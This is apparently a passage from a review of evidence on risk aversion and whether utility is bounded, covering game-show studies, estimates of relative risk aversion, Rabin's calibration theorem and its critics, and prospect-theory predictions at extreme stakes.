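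The odds in these games were never extreme, so a tendency to ignore small chances can't explain much of the contestants' caution. *Risk Aversion When Gains Are Likely and Unlikely*, by Pavlo Blavatskyy and Ganna Pogrebna, compares decisions in the Italian and British shows when a large prize was likely and unlikely. Contestants were no less risk-averse when the prize was unlikely, which also counts against the idea that people give small chances extra weight.

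### The same curve for winners and losers

*Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008) studies 51 contestants from the Dutch edition of the game show of that name, 47 from the German edition and 53 from the American one. The Dutch edition has prizes of up to €5 million and an average prize of about €400,000. The banker did not know what was in the contestant's briefcase, so the offers contained no hints about its contents.

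Most contestants were moderately risk-averse. In the third round of the Dutch show, 10 of the 51 contestants accepted offers of about 36% of the average remaining prize, when that average was around €410,000. No German or American contestant accepted less than half the average. Many people with more than €100,000 at stake turned down offers of 70% or more of the average.

Some contestants took gambles that no risk-averse agent would take. A Dutch contestant named Frank opened the briefcase with the last big prize, €500,000, which cut the average remaining prize from €102,006 to €2,508. Two rounds later he refused a sure €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, and won €10. Susanne, a German contestant who had been lucky throughout, turned down €125,000 for an even chance of €100,000 or €150,000, and won €150,000.

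Post and colleagues sorted the decisions by each contestant's luck so far. From the second round on, unlucky contestants in the Dutch show accepted 14% of offers, lucky ones 25%, and everyone else 31%. The German and American shows had the same ordering. A single utility curve can explain only part of this pattern. It can account for people with little left to win continuing to gamble, since they have little reason to be cautious over small sums. But it also predicts that people with a lot to win would accept offers most often, when in fact the middle group did.

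This makes any γ from a game show hard to interpret, because it averages over people whose willingness to gamble had changed within the past half hour. Post and colleagues explain the pattern with reference dependence, in which people judge a prize against what they had recently expected to win. With it, they correctly predict 85% of the Dutch decisions, compared with 76% using expected utility. They do not reject expected utility outright, because an unusual utility function that depended on past luck could also do better.

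### Ceilings that move with the stakes

Instead of assuming a constant γ, Post and colleagues used a more flexible curve called expo-power utility. For a prize x and existing wealth W, it is

u(x) = [1 − exp(−α(W + x)^(1−β))] / α.

When β = 0, this function is CARA utility apart from a constant factor, and as α approaches zero it becomes CRRA utility with γ = β. When α is above zero and β is below 1, utility has a ceiling of 1/α. The best fit for all three countries has such a ceiling, so at first sight the game show data support bounded utility.

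The fitted curves, like those that Cox and Sadiraj criticized, imply that the average contestant would prefer some fixed sure sum to an even chance of nothing or any prize, however large. That sum is about €76,000 for the Dutch show, €44,000 for the German show and €157,000 for the American show. These figures are too low to believe, since they imply that the average Dutch contestant would take €76,000 over an even chance of €1 billion. Post and colleagues consider the Dutch curve implausible at high stakes, because it implies that an even chance of €1 million is worth only about €70,000. The curve also predicts that lucky contestants would stop earlier than they did.

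Smaller stakes give even lower ceilings. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave people ten choices between a safe gamble that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person would choose the safe gamble four times. People chose it about five times on average, and about seven times when the payoffs were multiplied by 90, though fewer than 40 people faced these stakes. If only the payoffs count as wealth, γ rose from roughly 0.3 to roughly 0.8. Multiplying imaginary payoffs made little difference, which suggests surveys with imaginary stakes could understate people's caution.

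*Do the Wealthy Risk More Money?* (Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, 2005) also found that many people seek risk with small sums and avoid it with large ones.

Holt and Laury also fitted an expo-power curve, with α = 0.029, β = 0.269 and no existing wealth. A person with that curve would prefer $77 for sure to an even chance of nothing or any prize, however large. Post and colleagues calculate that a game-show contestant with the same curve would generally accept the offer in the first round, when the average offer was about a tenth of the average prize or less, but none of their 151 contestants did.

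Post and colleagues then ran the show in a classroom at Erasmus University, with a host, an audience and real money. For 40 students, they divided the Dutch prizes by 10,000, which made the average prize about €40. For another 40, they divided them by 1,000, which made the average about €400. The two groups behaved almost identically. On average they stopped at the same point in the game, and the highest offers they refused were 82.4% and 82.5% of the average remaining prize.

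Under the fitted curve for the first group, an even chance of €1,000 is worth only €36. The second group's curve is stretched roughly tenfold along the money axis. These curves can't be measuring the value of wealth, because the second group would then need about ten times as much money as the first to get equally close to its ceiling, even though both groups came from the same student population. A better explanation is that people judge a sum by comparing it with the other sums in the game, and that the ceiling appears because the fitted curve has to flatten somewhere near the top prize.

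The choice of formula also affects whether the fitted utility has a ceiling. According to Post and colleagues, Botti and others found that CARA utility, which always has a ceiling, fitted the Italian show better than CRRA or expo-power utility. Bombardini and Trebbi had described contestants on the same show with log utility, which has no ceiling. When Bombardini and Trebbi applied their method to 47 American games, they estimated an average γ of 0.25 or 0.64, depending on whether they assumed that contestants looked ahead to later offers. For 47 Dutch games, the two estimates were 0.38 and 2.00.

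### Estimates from saving and investment

Economists more often estimate γ from what households spend and save. A household that plans well should be indifferent between spending one more dollar today and investing it to spend later. This condition, the consumption Euler equation, links changes in spending to investment returns and includes γ as a parameter. In the simplest version, γ measures both dislike of risk and dislike of spending that varies from year to year, so an estimate could reflect either.

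Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, combined 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that separate the two. In a 2022 version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, they report an average estimate of 7.5 in economics studies and 45 in finance studies. They argue that publication bias inflated both figures. Researchers who get a negative or statistically insignificant γ tend to suspect a mistake and try again, or leave the result out. An estimate that is much too high attracts less suspicion, because nobody knows where the upper limit should be.

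This kind of filtering can be detected because imprecise studies produce both very low and very high estimates, and if the low ones go unpublished, the imprecise studies that remain will have a high average. Elminejad and colleagues therefore measured how estimates rise with their standard errors and calculated what a perfectly precise study would find. They got 0.7 to 1.1 for economics and 1.1 to 3.2 for finance, depending on the statistical model. Five other methods gave 0.4 to 1.2 for economics and 0.6 to 11 for finance. Their overall summary is 1 for economics and 2 to 7 for finance.

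The correction undermines many of the very high values of risk aversion that economists put into their models. The most common choice is 10, which would mean refusing a coin flip that risks 7.4% of one's wealth, however large the prize. But the corrected figures don't settle whether utility has a ceiling, because the economics average is almost exactly at the value that separates bounded from unbounded utility, and the finance range is entirely above it.

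These estimates also come from a narrow part of the utility curve, because a country's total consumption seldom changes by more than a few per cent in a year. Such data can measure how strongly people dislike small changes around their present standard of living, but inferring a ceiling on utility requires assuming that the same γ applies to people a million times richer.

### From a curve to a ceiling

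More or better data of the same kind would not remove that assumption. Any finite set of choices has a largest prize, M, and the choices place no restriction on utility above it. Suppose a curve with a ceiling fits every choice. We can keep that curve up to M and continue it with

u(M) + M · u′(M) · ln(w/M),

where u′(M) is the slope at M. The new curve joins the old one smoothly, still bends downwards and rises without limit. The reverse is just as easy. Replacing ln(w/M) with 1 − M/w gives any unbounded curve a ceiling, again without changing a single choice below M.

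Two people each have wealth of €100,000. The first has γ = 2 at every level of wealth. The second has the same utility curve up to €5 million and the logarithmic continuation after that. They would make the same choice about any gamble that could not leave them with more than €5 million. If both are offered a gamble with even chances of losing half their wealth and winning a prize, the first refuses however large the prize is, while the second accepts if winning would bring their wealth to at least about €13.6 million.

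Maurice Allais asked people how they valued increasingly large sums, without any gamble, and reported that their utility curves flattened at very large gains. His method is more direct than extrapolating from game shows, but it relies on people being able to imagine fortunes they have never had. It also measures how much people value money, and Alaoui and Penta show that the utility behind their choices between gambles may have a different shape.

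Even if γ is above 1, the resulting bound on utility can matter very little in practice. With γ = 1.01, utility has a ceiling, but a person would have to multiply their wealth by 2^100, or about 10^30, to get halfway there. If this person had $1 million, they would accept a coin toss that could win them all of the world's wealth, $10^15, even if losing left them with 4 cents. A person with log utility, which has no ceiling, would accept the same bet even if losing left them with a tenth of a cent.

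Caution increases quickly as γ rises further. The table gives the prize that would persuade someone to risk 90% of their wealth on a coin toss.

| γ | Multiple of wealth that offsets an even chance of losing 90% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.01 | 10.6 |
| 1.1 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 81 |
| 1.3 | 56 million |
| 1.31 | no prize |

Few estimates are precise enough to place a person in this table. Bombardini and Trebbi's middle estimate of 1.19 has a standard error of 0.10, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.38. The average contestant would take the bet for a tenfold gain if the true value were at the bottom of that interval, but would refuse it at any prize if it were at the top.

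## Rabin's theorem on small and large gambles

Choices between large gambles leave open whether utility has a ceiling, but expected utility theory implies an unrealistically low ceiling when applied to choices between small gambles. Matthew Rabin, an American economist, proved this in *Econometrica* in 2000. He showed that if someone who maximizes expected utility would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever their wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum of money. Plenty of people would turn down the first bet, but hardly anyone would turn down the second if the prize were a billion dollars.

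Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, credits Bengt Hansson with an earlier example. A person with CARA utility who is indifferent between $7 for sure and an even chance of $21 or nothing will keep the $7 whenever the chance of winning is below about 38%, however large the prize. Hansson's example depends on the CARA formula, whereas Rabin's theorem requires only that utility rises with wealth and is concave.

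### From a small bet to a ceiling

Suppose a person with wealth w refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. Then

u(w + 11) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 10).

The next 11 dollars together add no more utility than the last 10 did, so on average each adds at most 10/11 as much. Because the curve is concave, its slope at w + 11 is no steeper than its average slope over the next 11 dollars, and its slope at w − 10 is at least as steep as its average slope over the last 10. Marginal utility (the slope of the curve) therefore falls to at most 10/11 of its initial value over the $21 from w − 10 to w + 11.

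If the person would refuse the same bet at every level of wealth, marginal utility falls by at least this factor every $21. After 50 such steps, when the person is $1,050 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than 1% of what it is worth now. Cox and Sadiraj (2006), in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, add up the value of everything the person could still gain. Measured in dollars at today's margin, the first $21 is worth at most 21, the next $21 at most 21 × 10/11, and so on:

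21 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 21 × 11 = 231.

Unlimited wealth is therefore worth no more to this person than $231 would be if every dollar were worth as much to them as the first. Rabin states that refusing such a bet at every level of wealth implies that utility is bounded above.

Losses get worse at the same rate. Each further $21 lost costs at least 10% more utility than the previous $21, so losing $168, or eight steps, costs at least

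21 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 240.

That is more than 231, so the person will not accept an even chance of losing $168 for any prize.

Rabin's own proof lowers this figure to $100. *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited* (Balter, Chau and Schweizer, 2022) lowers it to $88 by comparing neighbouring $11 blocks of wealth, each of which adds at most 10/11 as much utility as the one below it, instead of slopes $21 apart. The figure can't go much lower, because an agent with CARA utility and an α of about 0.0091 per dollar is indifferent to the $10/$11 bet at every level of wealth but would risk $76 for a large enough prize. No prize would be large enough for this agent to risk $77.

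Rabin lists similar results for other bets, all at even odds:

| Bet that the person always refuses | Loss they would then not risk for any prize |
|---|---|
| Lose $100 or gain $101 | $10,000 |
| Lose $100 or gain $105 | $2,000 |
| Lose $100 or gain $110 | $1,000 |
| Lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | $20,000 |
| Lose $1,000 or gain $1,250 | $6,000 |
| Lose $10,000 or gain $12,500 | $60,000 |

The results become less strange as the stakes rise. Someone with modest savings might well refuse to risk $60,000 at even odds. The last row is absurd mainly because it assumes that a billionaire would also refuse to risk $10,000 for $12,500.

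### Refusals below $300,000

For a second table in his *Econometrica* paper, Rabin assumes that the person refuses the small bet only while their wealth is below $300,000, rather than at every level of wealth. Above $300,000, he assumes only that the utility curve doesn't start to bend upwards. The table below gives prizes that a person with $290,000 would still refuse in a larger bet at even odds. The figures come from the tighter calculations by Balter and colleagues.

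| Possible loss | Refuses lose $100/gain $101 | Refuses lose $100/gain $105 | Refuses lose $100/gain $110 | Refuses lose $100/gain $125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $415 | $483 | $601 | $1.1 billion |
| $1,000 | $1,107 | $1,918 | $2.4 million | $140 billion |
| $4,000 | $6,694 | $1.0 million | $192 million | $45 trillion |
| $10,000 | $38,730 | $23 million | $37 billion | $2 × 10^18 |
| $20,000 | $161,526 | $2.5 billion | $214 trillion | $1.1 × 10^26 |

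The prizes are so large because marginal utility falls steeply between $290,000 and $300,000. For someone who refuses to risk $100 for $110, that range contains about 90 steps of $110, and each step reduces the value of an extra dollar to at most 10/11 of what it was. At $300,000 an extra dollar is therefore worth less than a five-thousandth of what it was worth at $290,000. Even if its value never falls again, the prize has to be enormous to make up for a loss of a few thousand dollars.

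These prizes are all finite, however. The utility curve could be a straight line above $300,000, and the person would then accept any of these bets for a large enough prize. The refusals imply a ceiling on utility only if they continue at every level of wealth. Assuming them only up to $300,000 leads to choices that are just as unbelievable but doesn't imply a ceiling.

### What follows for bounded utility

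The theorem does not make a convincing case for bounded utility, because the ceiling it implies is implausibly low. People commonly refuse small favourable bets, and if they do so at every level of wealth, expected utility theory implies that their utility is bounded. But the bound is so low that the CARA agent above would prefer $77 for sure to an even chance of nothing or all the money in the world. Holt and Laury's fitted curve gave the same figure, and even the much higher ceilings fitted to the game shows were too low to believe.

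Since people would risk $100 for an even chance of a million, one of the theorem's assumptions must be wrong for them. Either they would accept the small bet at some levels of wealth, or they don't choose by the expected utility of their total wealth. Either way, refusing the small bet is not evidence that their utility has a realistic upper bound.

The theorem also affects how we should interpret refusals of large bets. If something other than the curvature of utility makes people refuse to risk $100 for $110, it may also be part of why they refuse to risk half their income. The leading candidate is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Suppose someone values every dollar gained equally but counts each dollar lost as 2.25 dollars. They would refuse a coin toss that doubles or halves their income, because the loss counts as 1.125 incomes and the gain as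 only one. They would accept the toss if the possible cut were a third. The survey by Barsky, Juster and colleagues would assign this person a γ between 1 and 2, which implies that utility has a ceiling. Yet they would risk half their income for any gain of more than 1.125 times that income, and they would risk any larger loss for a large enough prize.

The theorem can't show how much of the caution in that survey comes from loss aversion, which is an empirical question. Rabin accepts that diminishing marginal utility probably explains much of people's aversion to risks with their lifetime wealth, and objects only to using it to explain caution over stakes of up to about $1,000.

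### Whether people refuse at every level of wealth

Rabin describes the theorem as assuming nothing about utility except that it is increasing and concave. Gelman (2005), a statistician who likes the paper, thinks this understates the key premise, which is that the person refuses the small bet across a wide range of wealth. Under expected utility, that is already a strong claim about the shape of the utility curve.

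Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, dispute this premise. Refusing a bet over a range of wealth puts a lower limit on risk aversion, which they compare with published estimates of γ. They conclude that the paradoxes appear only for values of γ with no empirical relevance, and that refusing small gambles is consistent with expected utility.

Under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), an agent with log utility (γ = 1) refuses a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110 only if it has $1,100 or less. With γ = 2 the limit is $2,200, and with γ = 10 it is about $11,000. An agent with $290,000 would need a γ of more than 260 to refuse. A homeowner with that much wealth and an ordinary γ would therefore take the bet, so Rabin's argument, which assumes a refusal, would not apply.

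Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, reply that the argument works with a narrower range of wealth. Suppose someone refuses to risk $100 for $110 at their present wealth and at every level up to $20,000 above it. They must then refuse an even chance of losing $3,450 or gaining $10 million. They would also refuse to pay four cents for a 1 in 100,000 chance of $10 million, which is worth $100 on average.

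Someone who refuses the small bet at every wealth level between their present wealth and $30,000 below it will also turn down a gamble with 1,699 chances in 1,700 of winning $1 million and one chance of losing $30,000. They refuse because every $210 of loss raises the value of a dollar by at least 10%, so a dollar is worth about 800,000 times as much to them after a $30,000 loss as it is now. A ceiling on utility has little to do with this, since a utility curve that rises in a straight line above present wealth would give the same refusal.

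A shorter range makes the premise easier to believe but does not reduce the curvature. At a wealth of $50,000, refusing to risk $100 for $110 still requires a γ of about 45. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano are therefore right that an expected utility maximizer with a believable γ would accept. If people with ordinary wealth do refuse, that is evidence against the theory as a description of behaviour.

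People do refuse small favourable bets, at least in laboratories. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, offered 77 students in Rotterdam an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11, and 88% refused. Two students in each session played one of their choices for real, and a €10 participation fee covered any loss. The experiment tested each student at only one level of wealth, but the researchers argue that this hardly matters, because if most students who are €11 richer than you refuse the bet, you would probably refuse it too if you became €11 richer.

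Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?*, tested the premise more directly by varying the amount at stake for the same people. According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, 41 German students chose between a sure sum and an even chance of €100 less or €110 more. The sure sum was set at six values between €3,000 and €110,000. An arrangement with a casino gave each student a small chance of playing for real. A majority chose the sure sum at all six values.

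Two groups in India made similar choices in rupees, at a time when 50 rupees was a day's pay for them:

| Group | Sure sums | Even chance of | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 students, Germany | €3,000 to €110,000 | €100 less or €110 more | Sure sum each time |
| 30 students, India | 100 to 6,000 rupees | 20 less or 30 more | Sure sum each time |
| 40 students, India | 50 to 5,000 rupees | 50 less or 90 more | Sure sum each time |

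If an expected-utility maximizer made the first Indian group's choice at every sum in the range, and not only at the six the experimenters tried, then with 1,000 rupees in hand that person would refuse to risk 60 rupees at even odds for a prize of 10^30 rupees.

These are the best data on the premise, but they have weaknesses. A majority of students chose the sure sum at each of the six amounts, but perhaps no single student chose it all six times. At €110,000 the gamble also changes the outcome by only about a tenth of one per cent, so some students may have taken the sure sum because the difference seemed too small to think about. The sums also came from the experiment rather than the students' own bank accounts. But if utility depends on total wealth, the source of the money makes no difference, so the choices are still evidence against that theory.

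### Utility of income

In a 2001 article, Rabin and the economist Richard Thaler wrote that people who decline favourable gambles at modest stakes violate expected utility theory, and called the theory "an ex-hypothesis". They wanted a replacement that includes loss aversion and people's habit of considering each risky choice in isolation.

Cox and Sadiraj (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, object that the theorem refutes only one version of expected utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't specify whether the prizes in a gamble are levels of total wealth or amounts of income, meaning gains and losses from the gamble itself. Economists who study auctions generally use income. In that version, utility doesn't depend on a person's wealth, so refusing the small bet at every level of wealth shows only how the person weighs gaining $110 against losing $100.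 It implies nothing about the utility of gaining $220, so the theorem's steps toward a ceiling on utility don't follow.

In Cox and Sadiraj's example, the utility of gaining y dollars is y^0.9 when y is at least 1, and 0.9y + 0.1 for smaller gains and for losses. An agent with this function needs a prize of about $149 to risk $100 at even odds, so it refuses a prize of $110 whatever its wealth. It needs about $3,411 to risk $1,680, and about $24,750 to risk $10,000. These choices are cautious but reasonable. The function is also unbounded, so under utility of income, refusing the small bet at every level of wealth does not imply bounded utility.

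Peter Wakker, a Dutch decision theorist and one of Bleichrodt's co-authors, has long disagreed with this defence. Bleichrodt and colleagues consider utility of income to be the same thing as reference dependence. In their test, the same students faced the same final payoffs in two forms. In one form, a student received €11 and could then take a gamble that would either lose €10 or gain €11. In the other, a student received €1 and chose between a further €10 for sure and a gamble that paid €21 or nothing. In both forms, the student ended up with €11 by not gambling, and with €22 or €1 by gambling. The chance of winning was close to a half, adjusted slightly for how each student weighted probabilities.

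An agent who cares about total wealth must choose the same way in both forms, but 78% of the students chose the safe option in the first form and 62% in the second. Cox and Sadiraj can still call their theory expected utility theory, since their formula satisfies its axioms, but their agent has the same inconsistency. It may choose differently between identical final outcomes because someone has paid part of the money in advance. This matters a great deal if the theory is meant to tell people how to choose, as most arguments about ceilings on utility assume.

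The dispute over names does not affect the evidence for bounded utility. On both accounts, the students were judging gains and losses of about €10, and their refusals are not evidence of how much a billion euros would be worth to them.

### Curvature and probability weights in the Rotterdam experiment

Bleichrodt and colleagues also measured the utility curve directly. A student named the sum x that would make an even chance of x or €3 as good as an even chance of €25 or €16. The researchers then replaced the €25 with the student's answer and asked again, four times in all. The €25 and the four answers should be equally spaced in utility, whatever weight the student gives to a probability of a half. The average answers were about €60, €91, €126 and €156, so the steps were around €35, €31, €35 and €31, and the curve was almost straight over this range.

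A utility function curved enough to explain the refusals would have produced very different steps. Under the CARA function with α = 0.0091, a first step of €35 would have to be followed by steps of about €51 and €97, and no sum would be large enough for the fourth. The students therefore showed no sign of the low upper bound on utility that their refusals would imply under expected utility.

The researchers tested probability weighting in a similar way. If students give an even chance of winning less than half of the total weight, they might refuse the bet even though their utility is a straight line. On average, the chance of the better of two gains had to be 63% before students gave it half of the total weight. When the researchers raised the chance of winning €11 to each student's own figure, 74% still refused the bet. Prospect theory, the best-known theory of choice over gains and losses,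 requires a different correction because people weight probabilities of losses differently. After that correction, the average chance was 52%, and 87% refused.

In the experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, removing the visible loss reduced refusals from 78% to 62%, so most students still played safe when they could only gain. They attribute the remaining caution to pessimism about the chances of gains, which would make probability weighting a cause in that setting. Their conclusion that loss aversion is the only cause of the paradox therefore goes further than their data allow.

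### Other theories

Cox and Sadiraj extend Rabin's argument beyond expected utility by considering caution about gambles that involve only gains. Suppose someone prefers x dollars for sure to an even chance of x − 75 or x + 110, for every x above 75. Prospect theory, with its usual weights, gives the better outcome a weight of 0.42 and the worse one 0.58. The gamble is still favourable with these weights, so only a curved value function can explain the refusals. Repeating Rabin's steps then shows that this person prefers $6,000 for sure to a gamble with even chances of $4,000 and any larger sum, however large. Loss aversion doesn't help prospect theory avoid this result, because the gambles involve no losses. Cox and Sadiraj conclude that the calibration argument either has no general implications for expected utility theory or is a problem for every theory with a curved value function for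 gains.

It is less clear whether people have these preferences. The German students refused gambles that could lose them €100 or gain them €110. A linear utility function explains this if the better outcome gets a weight of at most 10/21, or 0.476, and the usual weight of 0.42 is low enough. For the two Indian groups, the weight would have to be at most 0.40 and 0.36. Those weights are lower than usual but not impossible, and a slightly curved utility function would raise both limits.

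Safra and Segal extend the theorem to another large group of theories, which still evaluate gambles by total wealth but don't average utilities by probability. Many of these theories are smooth, meaning that an agent choosing among very similar gambles behaves approximately as if it were maximizing expected utility. The utility function that describes these choices, called the local utility function, can differ across the space of gambles. Safra and Segal apply Rabin's steps to a local utility function, then use assumptions about how these functions change to extend the result to the original theory.

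The large gambles in Safra and Segal's theorem differ only slightly from those in the expected utility case. In one version, someone who refuses to risk $100 for $110 across a range of about $20,000 would turn down a gamble with a 1 in 4 chance of gaining $10 million and a 3 in 4 chance of losing $3,450. The published version (Safra and Segal 2008) presents the result as applying to non-expected-utility theories in general.

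This argument does not apply to theories with kinks. Safra and Segal use a case of Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion to show why their result requires smoothness. The agent in this case works out what a gamble is worth to it overall and counts only half of any amount above that value. At every level of wealth, it refuses to risk $100 at even odds for a gain of less than $200, and it accepts any even bet whose gain is more than twice its loss. Its utility has no upper bound, and it makes no absurd choices. An agent with linear utility who gives less weight to the better outcome can also be cautious about small bets and sensible about large ones.

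Safra and Segal try to cover these theories too, by assuming that people refuse the small bet even when they already face other risks. Bleichrodt and colleagues consider this assumption implausible and report that it alone rules out probability weighting. Other extensions avoid the smoothness assumption. Safra and Segal's *Calibration Results for Incomplete Preferences* does so for theories in which a mixture of two gambles always ranks between them. Freeman's *Calibration without reduction for non-expected utility* (2015) covers theories in which an agent may treat a two-stage gamble differently from a one-stage gamble with the same final odds.

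People are already uncertain about their future wages, house prices and investments. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2023) show in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that when this uncertainty is large enough, adding a small favourable bet can raise the chance of finishing above any given level of wealth. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then accept the bet, whatever their attitude to risk. Mu and colleagues prove that, with plausible amounts of background risk, no theory can have people avoid small gambles while also respecting this kind of dominance and taking their existing risks into account.

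This result covers prospect theory and rank-dependent utility, a theory with probability weights but no reference point. The last of the three conditions is the easiest to give up, because people probably look at a small bet without considering the rest of their finances, as Rabin and Thaler suggested. If so, a theory with kinks can explain why people refuse small bets only if they ignore their other risks.

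People may also take some of their wealth into account, but not all of it. Andersen, Lau and colleagues (2016) propose this partial integration as a solution to the calibration paradoxes, and identify special cases in which it fails. For example, someone with $100,000 and log utility who considers only 1% of their wealth behaves as if they had $1,000, so they refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. But they would also refuse any gamble that might lose them $1,000, because log utility is negative infinity at zero wealth. Partial integration works only if people consider more of their wealth when the stakes are higher, or if the utility of a total loss is finite.

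### Recent work

*A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (July 2026) proposes a model in which the weight on losses depends on the size of the bet. With wealth of $1,000, an agent with γ = 10 refuses to risk $10 to win $11, and refuses larger bets in the same proportion too. An agent in the new model refuses the small bet but accepts scaled-up versions, because the extra weight on losses shrinks as the bet grows.

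This avoids Rabin's chain of reasoning, but the direction of the change is questionable. Holt and Laury found that people became more cautious as real stakes increased, and few people who decline to risk $10 for $11 would happily risk $500 for $550. The absurd cases in Rabin's tables have prizes thousands of times larger than the loss, and people who weight losses about twice as heavily as gains at all stakes would already accept those gambles.

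*Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) examines choices that are partly random, so that the same person may accept a bet one day and refuse it the next. It finds that predictions from small stakes to large ones remain counterintuitive in this setting. It also shows that a person whose underlying utility is more risk-averse can choose the safer option less often than someone less risk-averse. An experimenter who counts safe choices could therefore rank two people in the wrong order, even before predicting what either would do at large stakes.

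## Other theories of risk and what they predict at extreme stakes

Loss aversion, probability weighting, or a tight household budget can each explain why someone refuses a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110. These explanations compete with bounded utility only if they also predict refusal no matter how large the prize is. We can compare them by calculating how large G must be before the agent accepts a 50-50 chance of losing $100 or gaining G, then repeating the calculation with a loss of $100,000.

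### Loss aversion

Prospect theory combines loss aversion with probability weights. Its agents value gains and losses from a reference point, usually their present position, instead of levels of total wealth. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed the version that most later studies use. A gain of x dollars has a value of x^0.88, and a loss of x dollars has a value of −2.25 · x^0.88. Each probability p becomes a weight,

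w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. This function gives small chances more weight than their probability and large chances less. The parameters are medians for 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who received a flat $25 and chose between imaginary gambles over a few hundred dollars at most.

An even chance gets a weight of 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss, so the agent accepts the bet when

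0.42 · G^0.88 ≥ 0.45 · 2.25 · 100^0.88,

which requires G to be at least $274. If the weights were equal, $251 would be enough. The students themselves wanted less, with a median of $202.

Because the exponent is the same for gains and losses, whether the agent accepts an even bet depends only on the ratio of the gain G to the loss. However large the loss, the agent will accept if the prize is large enough. The formula also leaves out the agent's wealth, so it predicts that someone whose entire savings were $100,000 would stake them all on a coin toss to win $274,000. It therefore predicts too much risk-taking at extreme stakes.

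An agent whose only source of caution was loss aversion of ordinary strength would accept an even chance of doubling its income or losing a third of it. About three quarters of the people surveyed by Barsky, Juster and colleagues refused that gamble, so ordinary loss aversion can't account for most of the caution in the survey. The rest could come from curved utility, a dislike of changing jobs, or loss aversion that grows with the stakes.

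Prospect theory is compatible with a ceiling on value but doesn't imply one, because the answer depends on the value function. Suppose a gain of x dollars is worth 1 − exp(−x/1,000), losses count 2.25 times as much as equal gains, and the probability weights stay the same. This agent will risk $100 on an even bet to win $263, so small bets hardly distinguish it from the previous agent. But no gain can be worth more than 1, so the agent refuses any even bet that risks about $531 or more, however large the prize.

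Tversky and Kahneman chose the power function because doubling the stakes roughly doubled the sure sum that students considered as good as the gamble. For gains, the sure sums rose slightly more slowly than the stakes. Because the stakes were so small, the data could not rule out a value function that flattens at much larger sums.

Monti, Grant and Osherson (2005), in *A note on concave utility functions*, found that students were more cautious at higher stakes. They asked 51 students at Rice and Princeton for the smallest gain that would make them accept an imaginary 50-50 bet. The median answers were $20 against a loss of $10, $500 against $200, and $3,500 against $1,100. The gain was 2, 2.5 and 3.2 times the loss, whereas the standard formula predicts a constant ratio. The students also named the chance of winning they would need if the gain and loss were equal. The average rose from 59%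 at $10 to 84% at $1,100.

Utility curves with or without a ceiling could explain the rising ratio. An agent with an exponential value function that reaches half its ceiling at about $1,480, and who counts losses double, would want prizes of $20, $421 and $3,500 to accept the three bets. An agent with log utility over a total of $4,220, who also counts losses of utility double, would want $20, $430 and $3,500. Asking about one larger loss would have distinguished them. If the possible loss were $1,500, the first agent would refuse at any prize and the second would accept for about $5,900.

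### Probability weights

Rank-dependent utility applies probability weights to levels of total wealth. In a gamble with two outcomes, if the better one has probability p, it gets a weight of w(p) and the worse one gets 1 − w(p). The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility uses the same formula for such gambles. She defends it as a theory of rational choice, in which an agent who knows the probabilities may reasonably care more about what happens if things go badly. A common example is w(p) = p², which gives an even chance of winning a weight of a quarter.

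With linear utility, an agent with this function needs $300 to risk $100, and $300,000 to risk $100,000. In general, weights alone can't produce refusal at any prize. The proof of the refusal test works just as well with decision weights in place of probabilities. If winning has any weight at all and utility is unbounded, some prize is large enough. (An agent that neglects small probabilities completely is an exception, but only for bets it is very unlikely to win.)

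The table gives the smallest prize each agent would accept. The first three have linear utility.

| Agent | Even odds, loss of $100 | Even odds, loss of $100,000 | 1% chance of winning, loss of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | $100 | $100,000 | $9,900 |
| Rank-dependent, Tversky and Kahneman's weights for gains | $138 | $138,000 | $1,710 |
| Risk-weighted, p² | $300 | $300,000 | $999,900 |
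| Prospect theory, power function | $274 | $274,000 | $6,330 |
| Prospect theory, exponential function | $263 | no prize | no prize |

The last column shows how much the choice of weights matters for long shots. The agent with Tversky and Kahneman's power function accepts a bet that loses about $36 on average, while Buchak's agent requires a prize a hundred times the fair one.

When utility has a ceiling, probability weights affect how large a possible loss must be before no prize can offset it. For an agent with γ = 2, the smallest share of wealth that no prize offsets equals the weight on winning. For an even bet, that share is 50% without probability weighting, 42% with Tversky and Kahneman's weight for gains, and 25% with p². An economist who ignored the weights and saw someone refuse to risk 25% of their wealth at any prize would estimate a γ of about 3.4.

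### An infinite price for the St Petersburg game

Prospect theory gives small chances extra weight, which can make the predicted price of a gamble with unlimited prizes infinite. Blavatskyy's *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?* applies the theory to a version of the game whose first prize is $2. For very small chances, w(p), the weight given to a probability p, is close to p^0.61. Each further toss halves the probability, which multiplies the weight by about 0.66, and doubles the prize, which multiplies its value by 2^0.88, or about 1.84. Each possible ending therefore adds about 21% more value than the one before, so the total has no limit.

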